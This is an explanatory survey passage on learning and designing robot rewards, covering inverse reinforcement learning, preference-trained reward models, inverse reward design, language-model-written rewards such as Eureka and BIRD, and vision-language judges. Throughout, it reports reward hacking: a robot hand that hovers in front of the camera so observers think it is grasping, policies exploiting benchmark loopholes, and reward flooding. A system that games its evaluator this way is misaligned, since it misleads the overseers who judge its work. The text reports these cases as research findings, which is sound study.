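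## Learning the reward from demonstrations, preferences and imperfect designs

Quality-diversity search still needs a handwritten success condition. For many tasks nobody can write a good one, but people can often do the task or recognise when a robot has done it well. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that they drive competently but could not confidently write a reward function for "driving well". Researchers have tried to infer rewards from demonstrations, from people's choices between video clips, and from handwritten rewards that may be wrong.

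### Many rewards explain the same demonstration

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that a given behaviour maximizes. Ng and Russell found in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that a key difficulty is ambiguity, because many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

Suppose somebody steers a robot around a wall to a lamp by the shortest route. This demonstration fits a discounted reward of 1 for touching the lamp. It also fits a penalty of 1 for every step before arrival, or a reward for reaching that spot on the floor. It even fits a reward of zero for everything, since every route is then equally good. The differences between these rewards matter if someone moves the lamp, because a robot that learned to reach the spot on the floor will go to where the lamp used to be.

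Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats other behaviours by the widest margin. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also favoured rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. These rules of thumb exclude a reward that is zero everywhere, but they can't determine whether the reward depends on the lamp or the floor beneath it.

More demonstrations of the same kind don't help either, because even perfect knowledge of the best behaviour does not identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can identify it, up to a constant, if the demonstrator's choices are slightly random and favour better actions. In the lamp example, somebody could repeat the demonstration with the lamp in several places. The randomness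 helps because people make minor mistakes more often than serious ones, so the frequency of a mistake indicates how much reward it loses.

Many later methods model demonstrators in this way. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the version in its title as the most popular at the time. This version looks for the most random policy that matches the demonstrations, to assume as little as possible about anything they don't show.

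### Matching a driver without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform as well as a demonstrator without working out which reward is correct. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features φ, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane or has just hit something. The weights w are unknown. For any policy π, they add up how much of each feature it collects over time:

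$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big],\qquad \text{return}=w\cdot\mu(\pi)$$

A robot whose feature totals match the demonstrator's earns the same return, whatever the weights are.

The algorithm begins with a random policy. It finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin, then trains a new policy to maximize the reward with those weights. It repeats this until no weights of a limited size let the demonstrator beat every policy found by more than a small margin. If the true weights are within that limit, at least one of these policies is nearly as good as the demonstrator, and a person can look through them and pick one.

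Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm in a simulated car that drove faster than the other traffic on a motorway. One of them demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, and the algorithm reproduced all five. In the careful style, the demonstrator never hit another car and the learned policy almost never did. In the style where the goal was to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator spent 11.7% of the time in collisions and the learned policy 13.3%.

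The inferred reward weights are less reliable than the driving they produce. In one style, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, hitting any in the way. The algorithm inferred a large reward for being in the middle lane and a very small one for collisions, although the demonstrator was supposed to be indifferent to them. On a different road, a car trained on those weights might steer toward collisions. Abbeel and Ng make no guarantee about the weights, only about performance in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

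Their method also relies on people to list the features. If the list for a care robot omits the force on a patient's arm, the robot can match a nurse on every listed feature and still press too hard. The method does remove the need to choose weights, which designers often get badly wrong, according to audits of driving rewards.

### Choosing between two clips

People can judge behaviour they could never demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot with one leg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips and asked which clip was closer to the goal. People could also call the clips equally good or impossible to compare. A neural network called a *reward model* then learned to assign rewards that explained the answers.

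If R_A and R_B are the total rewards that the model predicts for clips A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. If clip A has a total of 3 and clip B a total of 2, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person picks A. With a gap of 5 instead of 1, the chance is over 99%. People occasionally slip even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. This lowers the two probabilities to 71% and 94%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the answers people actually gave as probable as possible.

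The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards, so the answers do not determine the reward's zero point. Adding 1 to the reward at every step would not change the predictions for clips of equal length, but in a task that ends on success, it could teach a robot to delay finishing. Christiano and colleagues normalized the predicted rewards to average zero. They also modified their simulated tasks to avoid revealing the goal through rules such as ending a trial when the robot falls.

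Training runs in a loop. The robot practises with the reward model's predictions as its reward. The program cuts clips from this practice and sends pairs of them to a person. The reward model learns from all the answers so far, and the robot continues practising with the updated reward. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and chose the pairs on which their predictions differed most, although this made learning worse on some tasks.

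Collecting all the human feedback at the start of training can produce strange results. In the video game Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so their rallies became very long. Clips from early training presumably contained few such rallies, so people had little chance to reject them.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, learning from 700 human answers about which clips were better nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. On most tasks, a human answer was between half as useful and just as useful as one computed from the true reward. A four-legged robot learned better from human answers than from computed ones, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The handwritten reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. Each result with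 human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

The more important test was a backflip, for which the simulator had no built-in reward. A person gave 900 answers in less than an hour, and a one-legged robot learned from them to flip backwards, land upright and repeat the movement. The robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that writing a reward for the same trick took two hours. The written reward multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depended partly on the robot's height. It also produced a backflip, but one that OpenAI considered much less elegant.

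The researchers both gave the feedback for the backflip and judged the outcome, so this single comparison is weak evidence about which method is better. But it shows that a person can specify a backflip without knowing how to write a formula for one.

### A hand that only seemed to grasp

In another of these experiments, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object while people judged it on a screen. Instead, it learned to hover between the object and the camera, where it seemed to be holding the object because a single camera gives few clues about depth.

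People approved of these clips, the reward model learned to predict their approval, and the policy learned to produce more clips like them. Dharna and colleagues describe this as shaping what the observer sees instead of learning the skill. The policy could learn this without any model of an observer, because hovering was easier than controlling a grasp and earned the same reward.

OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. The reward model was probably working well, since it correctly predicted people's judgments. More judgments from the same camera angle would have strengthened its prediction that hovering was good. The fix had to change what people could see, and a second camera might have worked equally well. Neither would help with something video doesn't show, such as how tightly the hand squeezes.

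### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Rewards learned from preferences can fail even when every preference label is correct. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) calculated the labels from a known true reward instead of asking people. Their simulated robot arms had to reach a point, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons, tested it on comparisons it had not seen, and then used it to train a policy.

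| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On all three tasks, the worse policy scored higher than the better one under the learned reward. In reaching, for example, the worse policy scored 45.0 and the better one 3.4. The learning algorithm had therefore optimized the reward successfully, but the reward itself was wrong.

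Tien and colleagues attribute these failures to *causal confusion*, in which a model relies on something that occurred alongside success in its data but did not cause it. In the reaching data, high rewards coincided slightly more often with fast joint movement, and the trained arm folded itself up and spun. In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face. The reward model learned to reward movement towards the back of the head, so the policy could score higher by carrying the spoon past the mouth.

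A simplified version of the feeding task shows how a reward model can be so accurate and so harmful. The true reward at each step is minus the distance between spoon and mouth in centimetres. The learned reward is the same, except that it wrongly counts distances behind the mouth as negative.

| Position of the spoon | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | −10 | −10 |
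| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | +20 |

If only 2% of the test comparisons include a position behind the mouth, the model gets at least 98% of the comparisons right. But a policy that maximizes the learned reward holds the spoon behind the patient's head. Its *regret*, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy, is 20 per step. If only 0.1% of the comparisons included such a position, the model's accuracy would rise to at least 99.9%, and the regret would still be 20 per step.

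Test accuracy is an average over the data, whereas training pushes a policy towards the behaviour whose reward the model most overestimates. A low average error therefore does not guarantee low regret unless the data contain enough of every behaviour the policy might reach. For the same reason, the guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues for correlated proxies weakens as a policy moves away from the reference policy. Tien and colleagues observed this problem in practice when some models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data.

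They also looked for what makes the confusion worse. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching. It did not help with feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position, which was necessary for the reward model. Making the simulated answers less reliable greatly reduced performance, while test accuracy stayed high.

Hiding relevant information did serious damage too. When the reward model for feeding could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food either. (With full information, the reward model in this comparison led to 97% success, compared with 60% in the main experiment, so the results depend a good deal on the set-up.)

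Scratching was the hardest task to repair. More data, a larger reward model and fewer irrelevant inputs all failed. Performance improved sharply only when Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether the robot had just made a proper scratch, meaning a new point of contact without too much force. Somebody has to write the rule for that input, so this fix restores much of the work that learning the reward was supposed to avoid.

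*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the problem *reward confusion* and relates it to a similar failure in policies. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always on the right, so agents could learn to run right instead of getting the coin. The reward was correct but the policy learned the wrong goal, so a better reward model would not have helped.

Tien and colleagues tried penalizing policies for leaving the range of the training data, but the policy exploited the penalty too and performed even worse. Laidlaw and colleagues had more success with a related penalty, so how the difference is measured may matter. Another remedy is to keep asking people for their preferences during training, as Christiano and colleagues did. Anyone who saw a clip of the spoon behind the patient's head would surely reject it. Tien and colleagues explored this remedy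 only briefly, and it works only for mistakes that a person can see in a clip.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers who have already written a reward can use it as a starting point. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted in the settings they had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward works well on maps of dirt and grass, but then the robot encounters lava, which she never considered.

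Let w* be the weights that express what she really wants, w̃ the weights she wrote and M̃ the environment she wrote them for. The method assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^*\!\cdot\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

Here ξ is the robot's behaviour in M̃ when it follows the written reward, and φ(ξ) counts features of that behaviour, such as squares of grass crossed. A designer is more likely to write a reward if the resulting behaviour is good by her true standard, and β expresses how reliably she does this. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w*, given what she wrote.

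Suppose she could have written only two rewards, one that sends the robot over eight squares of dirt and one that sends it over four squares of grass. Each square of dirt is worth −1, and the robot initially considers it equally likely that each square of grass is worth −3 or −1. If grass is worth −3, the dirt route is worth −8 and the grass route −12, so with β = 1 she would write the first reward 98% of the time. If grass is worth −1, the grass route is worth −4, and she would write the first reward only 2% of the time. After seeing that she wrote the first reward, the robot is 98% sure that grass is worth −3.

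Her choice provides no information about lava, because neither route crosses any. Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that a square of lava is worth −10, 0 or +10. On a new map, the direct route crosses four squares of dirt and one of lava, while a detour crosses nine squares of dirt.

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
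| Direct | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Detour | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

Uncertainty about the reward is not enough to keep a robot safe, because a robot that maximizes the average reward across the possible reward functions still drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. They acknowledge that this robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason, and they suggest having it ask the designer about anything unfamiliar.

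Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which option has the best worst case, even though it doesn't change which has the best average. Of the reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the robot's typical behaviour in the designer's original environment worked best, probably because the test maps closely resembled the original ones.

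They designed the reward for grid maps without lava, then tested the method on maps that were 5% lava. When the robot had a sensor that identified each terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed gave different readings for lava, one identifying it as grass and the other as the target. The robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

The method also worked when the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 raw measurements per square, as long as the reward was a weighted sum of those measurements. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. This is worrying for robots that rely on classifiers to recognise their surroundings.

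The researchers chose the written rewards themselves, so the experiments do not test the assumption about how people design rewards. Trial-and-error design makes the assumption more plausible, because designers adjust a reward until the behaviour looks right in the settings they test. But about half of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study wrote a reward that failed in some layout. If a reward keeps an agent beside the water, this method would treat staying there as evidence of what the designer wanted.

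### Showing designers where their reward may fail

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses the same probability model to help designers revise their rewards before a robot is deployed. The program keeps a range of rewards that the designer might have meant and looks for a new environment in which the designer's next revision would narrow that range most. A map is much more useful if some of these rewards lead the robot across the lava and others lead it around, because the designer's response adds nothing when they all produce the same route.

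The designer watches how the robot behaves under the current reward in the proposed environment, then revises the reward. The revision can cover every environment so far or only the new one, and earlier research found that covering only the new one was less of a burden. The program then updates its range of candidates and proposes another environment.

He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the method improved rewards faster than showing the designers random roads or the most crowded ones. In one example, a road with only two other cars exposed a reward that made the car crash, although that road would have counted as easy if judged by crowding.

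He and Dragan then ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts had ten minutes to get to know the features, then designed rewards over four rounds. The study compared three ways of choosing the next road and produced 36 reward designs. There was no true reward to measure against, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules against faults such as collisions, leaving the track and stopping. Rewards designed with their method produced the fewest violations on average.

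Some of the roads that experts rated most revealing involved near misses that broke none of the seven rules. A program that searched only for rule violations would have overlooked them. However, the study did not compare the method with experts choosing their own test roads, so it does not show how much the method would improve on ordinary practice.

The method can propose only environments that its simulator can generate, so the designer will never see lava if nobody has included it. The method also needs a lot of computation, because the program has to plan a route for every candidate reward in every candidate environment. With 1,000 of each, it has to make a million plans per round. He and Dragan could run many plans at once for their simple car, but they consider it impractical to do a full reinforcement learning run for each combination.

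### Human effort and the errors that remain

| Method | What people provide | Reported effort | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten reward | A formula | Two hours for a backflip | Omissions, bad weights and loopholes |
| Demonstrations | Examples and a list of features | Two minutes per driving style | Ambiguous rewards and missing features |
| Clip comparisons | Choices between pairs of clips | Under an hour for a backflip | Misleading views and causal confusion |
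| Inverse reward design | A formula and the settings it was meant for | Not tested with people | Needless caution and designers' mistakes |
| Assisted design | Repeated revisions of a formula | Four rounds of design | Situations missing from the simulator |

These efforts are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and the figures leave out the work of building simulators and choosing features. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* says that comparisons generally take less effort than expert demonstrations. Driving may be an exception, since demonstrating took two minutes at the wheel, while judging clips took an hour. Nobody could have demonstrated the one-legged robot's backflip.

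Practice time is a bigger obstacle for physical robots. The 70 hours of practice behind the backflip would take a real robot nearly three days without a break. Every robot in the experiments described here was simulated, and only He and Dragan's study tested its method with a group of outside experts designing rewards.

More recent work combines these approaches or trains reward models on video. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps a handwritten proxy reward and corrects it with simulated preferences. The drawer-opening experiment in *CriticHack* showed that a learned visual reward can raise a robot's success rate while making some failures more common.

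## Rewards written by language models

Booth and colleagues found that experts design rewards by trial and error. Since 2023, language models have taken over much of that work. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) and *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions as short Python programs, trained simulated robots on each program, then had the model improve it based on the results.

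### How the loop works

In Eureka, the model receives a short task description and the part of the simulator's source code that lists what a reward can use, such as joint angles or the position of a pen. The researchers leave out any reward the code already contained. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The model writes 16 different reward programs.
2. The system trains a policy on each program that runs without errors.
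3. A fitness function F, which comes with the benchmark, scores each policy.
4. The system keeps the reward whose policy scored highest, and gives the model a summary of how F and each term of that reward changed during training.
5. The model writes 16 revised programs, and the cycle repeats for five rounds.

Eureka runs this search five times per task, so it can try up to 400 rewards. The summary in step 4 guides the model's changes. The prompt includes suggestions, such as rescaling, rewriting or dropping a term whose value hardly changed during training. When the researchers gave the model only F, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

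Text2Reward can instead revise a reward using a person's comments. The person watches a video of the trained robot and types what is wrong, without seeing any code. In one test, the instruction was for a four-legged robot to lie down, with no orientation specified. After seeing the result, a user asked for the other orientation, and training with the next reward produced it.

### One round on a button

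*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round of Eureka on a task in which a simulated arm presses a button. The language model wrote eight reward programs, and all eight passed the checks for coding errors. The system trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of trials and the worst in none.

Eureka kept the best reward and discarded the other seven. It then gave the model data on how that reward's terms, including reaching, pressing and centring, had changed during training, and the model wrote a revised version. Checking the code had not separated the best reward from the worst, so the system had to train the policies and measure their success.

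### Better than experts, by the benchmark's measure

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. They reported that its rewards outperformed experts' rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 of the 29 tasks in their detailed results. Text2Reward performed about as well as or better than expert rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

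Eureka also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen, which the researchers describe as a first. The hand learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then to follow the sequence that makes up a spin. A policy trained on the spin from the start never completed a cycle.

The comparison with experts gave each side an advantage. The researchers used learning settings that suited the experts' rewards, but they judged the results by F, which Eureka had also used to choose its rewards. An expert's reward that discouraged jerky movement might have produced a better robot with a lower score on F.

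Some of these fitness functions are crude. In one task, two robot hands must pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but the published F only checks whether the spout is close to the bucket, so holding the kettle upright beside the bucket counts as success.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the fitness function F may not match what people want. They therefore trained a simulated humanoid to run using typed comments instead of F, and asked 20 students from outside the project to compare it with the humanoid trained on Eureka's best reward. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran slightly slower.

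### From simulation to a real robot

In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy with Eureka's reward and tested it on a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The policy could not walk. In simulation, a robot can often score higher by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally, and nothing in training discouraged this.

DrEureka adds safety instructions to the prompt. It also has the language model set the ranges for *domain randomization*, which varies friction, mass and other physical properties during training so that the policy can cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. The task was to run along a 5 m track at 2 m/s.

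| Reward and training | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka's reward, no randomization | 0 m/s | 0 m |
| DrEureka's reward, no randomization | 1.21 m/s | 4.17 m |
| Human-designed reward and randomization | 1.32 m/s | 4.17 m |
| DrEureka, average of 16 randomizations | 1.66 m/s | 4.64 m |
| DrEureka, best of 16 randomizations | 1.83 m/s | 5.00 m |

The first two rows differ only in the reward, so the safety instructions probably enabled the robot to walk. The average of the 16 policies is a fairer comparison with the human design than the best policy is, because DrEureka could not identify the best one before testing them all on the robot.

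In a second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube as far as it could. The human-designed policy rotated it 3.2 radians, about half a turn. DrEureka's policies averaged 4.7 radians and the best reached 9.4, but some dropped the cube.

DrEureka also trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no existing reward to copy. In the laboratory, with a strap to catch it, the robot stayed on the ball for 15 seconds on average. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it once kept going for over four minutes.

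People wrote the safety instructions for DrEureka, although Ma and colleagues describe it as working without human supervision. The instructions for running gave the height of the robot's torso and specified smooth leg movements that avoided the joint limits. Those for the yoga ball included a suggested weight for any penalty on motor torque. The designers put some of their knowledge into the prompt instead of the reward formula, much as Floreano and Mondada had put theirs into the robot's surroundings.

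### Fourteen methods in one framework

Researchers soon proposed many variations on this loop, but tested them with different language models, robots and training budgets. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a framework that implements 14 published methods as settings of one program. The study compared six of these methods on 21 simulated tasks from four benchmarks: Meta-World (a robot arm), MuJoCo (simple moving bodies), Assistax (care robots) and HumanoidBench. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards.

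The most important difference between the methods is how they evaluate a trained policy. *Supervised* methods use the benchmark's own measures. In this comparison, most of them ranked candidates by task success on Meta-World and by the *reference reward*, a handwritten reward that comes with each task, on other benchmarks. *Unsupervised* methods work without either measure. RDA, for example, uses a vision-language model to judge from images how fully the robot completed the task. Only unsupervised methods could work for a task like tidying a bedroom, which has no benchmark score.

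| Method | What ranks the candidates | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Benchmark | Keeps only the best reward |
| REvolve | Benchmark | Evolves several separate groups of rewards |
| RF-Agent | Benchmark | Searches a tree of earlier rewards |
| R* | Benchmark | Swaps terms between rewards |
| CARD | Nothing | Writes one reward per round |
| RDA | Vision-language model | Divides the task into subtasks |

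(REvolve originally relied on people's preferences, but BIRD uses its automated version. CARD shows the benchmark score to the language model without using it to rank rewards.)

Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four. REvolve was strongest on every benchmark except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. None of the other methods consistently beat another by a clear margin. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than the researchers expected given that it had a tenth of the training.

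### Four design choices that helped

The study also tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA or CARD, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each policy at the point in training where it earned the most from its own reward
- summarizing the feedback to the language model
- ranking rewards by task success
- letting the model see the last four turns of the conversation

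Even if none of the 30 had any real effect, on average about one would look helpful by chance, so the list of four may include a false positive. Many of the researchers' own ideas made no clear difference, including writing fewer candidates in later rounds.

The researchers then tried 24 combinations of settings, starting from RDA, on four Meta-World tasks. They stopped at one that beat RDA by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 and called it ERA-U. Changing a single setting, so that the reference reward ranks the candidates instead of the vision-language model, gave a supervised version, ERA-S. In a ranking over all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. They kept these places when the researchers left out the tasks they had used for development. (One sentence in the study says that ERA-U ranks below REvolve, which doesn't fit this ranking.)

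ERA-U's success suggests that a search can do well without a benchmark score. However, the researchers had used task success to choose among the 24 combinations, so the score influenced the design of the method even though the searches themselves did not use it.

The searches succeeded without rediscovering the handwritten rewards. In a separate test of four methods, the researchers measured how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward. Over five rounds, this distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task, and rose in ten. Rewards closer to the reference did not produce better policies.

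### Diagnosing failed rewards

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, examined why some of these rewards fail. They worked mostly with small grid worlds, where an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The environment rewards only success, and the language model adds rewards for intermediate steps.

Two faults were common in the reward programs that language models wrote. In *reward flooding*, small repeated rewards add up to more than the reward for finishing. One program gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. If the goal is worth 1, then 50 steps forward give as much reward as reaching it. Other programs were wrong about how the environment's code worked, for instance by mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions.

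Their remedy is to train briefly on a reward, look for signs of trouble and tell the model what seems wrong. For example, an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggers a warning about reward hacking. The table gives success rates after full training.

| Task | No added reward | First attempt | After diagnosis | Handwritten reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, larger grid | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
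| Key in a corridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| Gap in a lava field | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| Four rooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

On the last two tasks, the agent did best with no added reward. The gains on the first two came partly from better instructions, because the revision prompts listed common mistakes to avoid and the original prompt did not. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated those two tasks with three language models, giving the first attempt the same warnings and a full description of the environment. Revision still raised the average in five of six comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

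Much of the benefit of revision may come from having several attempts. On the larger key-and-door task, first attempts tended either to work well or to fail badly. If 58% of them work, the chance that at least one of three works is 1 − 0.42³, or 93%. Generating three independent rewards and keeping the best after a short trial gave a similar success rate of 92%. BIRD found a similar pattern with a fixed budget of 16 candidates. On seven of ten Meta-World tasks, Eureka did about as well writing them all at once as over several rounds. More rounds of feedback did help on three harder tasks.

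The warnings can also do harm. Two simulated running tasks had no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero while the reward was in the hundreds or thousands. This mismatch triggered the rule's reward-hacking warning every time, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of its reward. Correcting the rule stopped the false alarms but did not clearly improve results. On one of the tasks, which used a one-legged hopper, training for longer on the standard reward worked much better than any revision, which suggests that the reward was not the main problem.

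### Do higher scores mean better behaviour?

A search needs a score to choose between rewards, whether it revises them or simply draws more of them. To check what their scores measured, two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated from 1 to 5 how fully the robot had completed the task. For most clips they also rated how natural the robot's behaviour was, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected the task to be done. These two were the only raters, and they didn't know which method had produced a clip, but they did know the purpose of the study.

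| Benchmark | Average score | Average completion rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

(Scores and ratings run from 0 to 1.)

The two weak correlations seem to have different causes. On Assistax, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark did. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place. The benchmark measures contact directly, so its scores for those clips were probably more accurate. The Assistax correlation is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.76. On HumanoidBench, the raters gave much lower scores than the benchmark, which rewarded upright, forward-moving behaviour that they did not consider walking or crawling.

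Of the 67 HumanoidBench policies in the clips, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural, so a high score doesn't guarantee natural movement. But the raters gave the lowest possible naturalness rating in 70 of 73 judgments on this benchmark. Low-scoring policies looked just as bad, so the nine cases don't show that pursuing a high score made the movement worse.

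The researchers also wrote two simple controllers by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the high-scoring trained policies. This is stronger evidence against the reference rewards because it shows that the loophole is in the benchmark's reward, regardless of the method or learning algorithm a designer uses.

The scratching robot that pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons also earned a high reference reward, but it scored poorly on a second reward that Assistax provides to represent human preferences. A search that used both rewards might have rejected the robot's policy.

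The two raters agreed less about naturalness (correlation 0.54) than about completion (0.83), though each figure comes from about 20 clips. Designers would therefore have to define naturalness before adding it to the score.

### What automation leaves to people

Language models have made the search for rewards faster. One Eureka run tests up to 80 rewards in less than a day on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The resulting reward is code that a designer can read and correct.

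But a wider search is also more likely to find flaws in the score. Suppose each candidate reward independently has a 5% chance of producing a policy that exploits such a flaw, and that this policy outscores every policy that does the task as intended. A designer who tries three rewards and keeps the best has a 14% chance of ending up with an exploit, while a search that tries 40 has an 87% chance. Better language models may write fewer bad rewards, but the search will still keep an exploit if it finds one that outscores the intended behavior.

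The claim that automation has solved reward design is therefore justified only where a reliable measure of success already exists. A simulator can supply one for pressing a button, where most of the difficulty was writing a reward that a robot could learn from. An automated search for a reward for bathing a patient needs a measure that covers force, comfort and anything else the patient cares about. People still have to identify these attributes, whether they put them in the score, the prompt or their comments on a video.

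ERA-U partly avoids this by replacing the score with a vision-language model's judgment. It also gives the model information about the simulator's state, which could reveal problems that don't show up in images. But the search then optimizes for the model's judgment, so a policy that the model wrongly rates highly will survive selection.

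## Vision-language models as judges of robot success

ERA-U ranked its rewards by showing images to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Other researchers use such a model's judgments as the reward itself. This is most attractive on physical robots, where there is no simulator to check whether a drawer is open and a person would otherwise have to watch every attempt.

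### From video to a number

Visual rewards are older than vision-language models. Researchers used to train a separate classifier for each task on images of the finished job, then reward the robot when its camera image looked finished to the classifier. *CriticHack* traces this approach from success classifiers in 2018 to vision-language success detectors in 2023. A vision-language model can judge a new task from a written description, in several ways:

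| Method | What the model receives | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | An image and a sentence such as "the drawer is open" | How well they match, from −1 to 1 |
| Success question | A video and "Has the robot opened the drawer?" | 1 for yes, 0 for no |
| Progress score | A video and a scale | A grade from 1 to 5, or a percentage |
| Comparison | Two images or clips | 1 if the later one is closer to the goal, −1 if not |

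For the similarity method, a model such as CLIP converts the image and the sentence into lists of numbers called *embeddings*. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$r=\frac{e_{\text{text}}\cdot e_{\text{image}}}{\|e_{\text{text}}\|\,\|e_{\text{image}}\|}$$

In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found three faults in this reward on simulated arm tasks. The embeddings grouped images by camera angle more than by task. The score fluctuated and sometimes fell as the arm got closer to the goal. Instructions also matched images of other tasks nearly as well as images of their own task. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that researchers evaluated two such rewards, VLM-RM and RoboCLIP, only in simulation.

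### A judge trained on robot videos

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to give progress scores. Large collections of robot video contain mostly successes, which teach a model little about failure, so the team made failures out of successful videos. For example, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with the instruction "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos short so that the robot seemed to stop partway. They then added RoboArena, a set of real successes and failures that people had scored.

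The scores run from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for meeting every requirement. The team trained two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 45,000 scored examples. They then tested 22 models on 2,831 other examples from 14 kinds of robot, with each label checked by a person. The larger of the two trained models, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error, 0.67 points. GPT-5 mini came next with 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically for robotics, came 11th with 0.91. Training the smaller RoboReward model without the artificial failures raised its error from 0.85 to 1.45.

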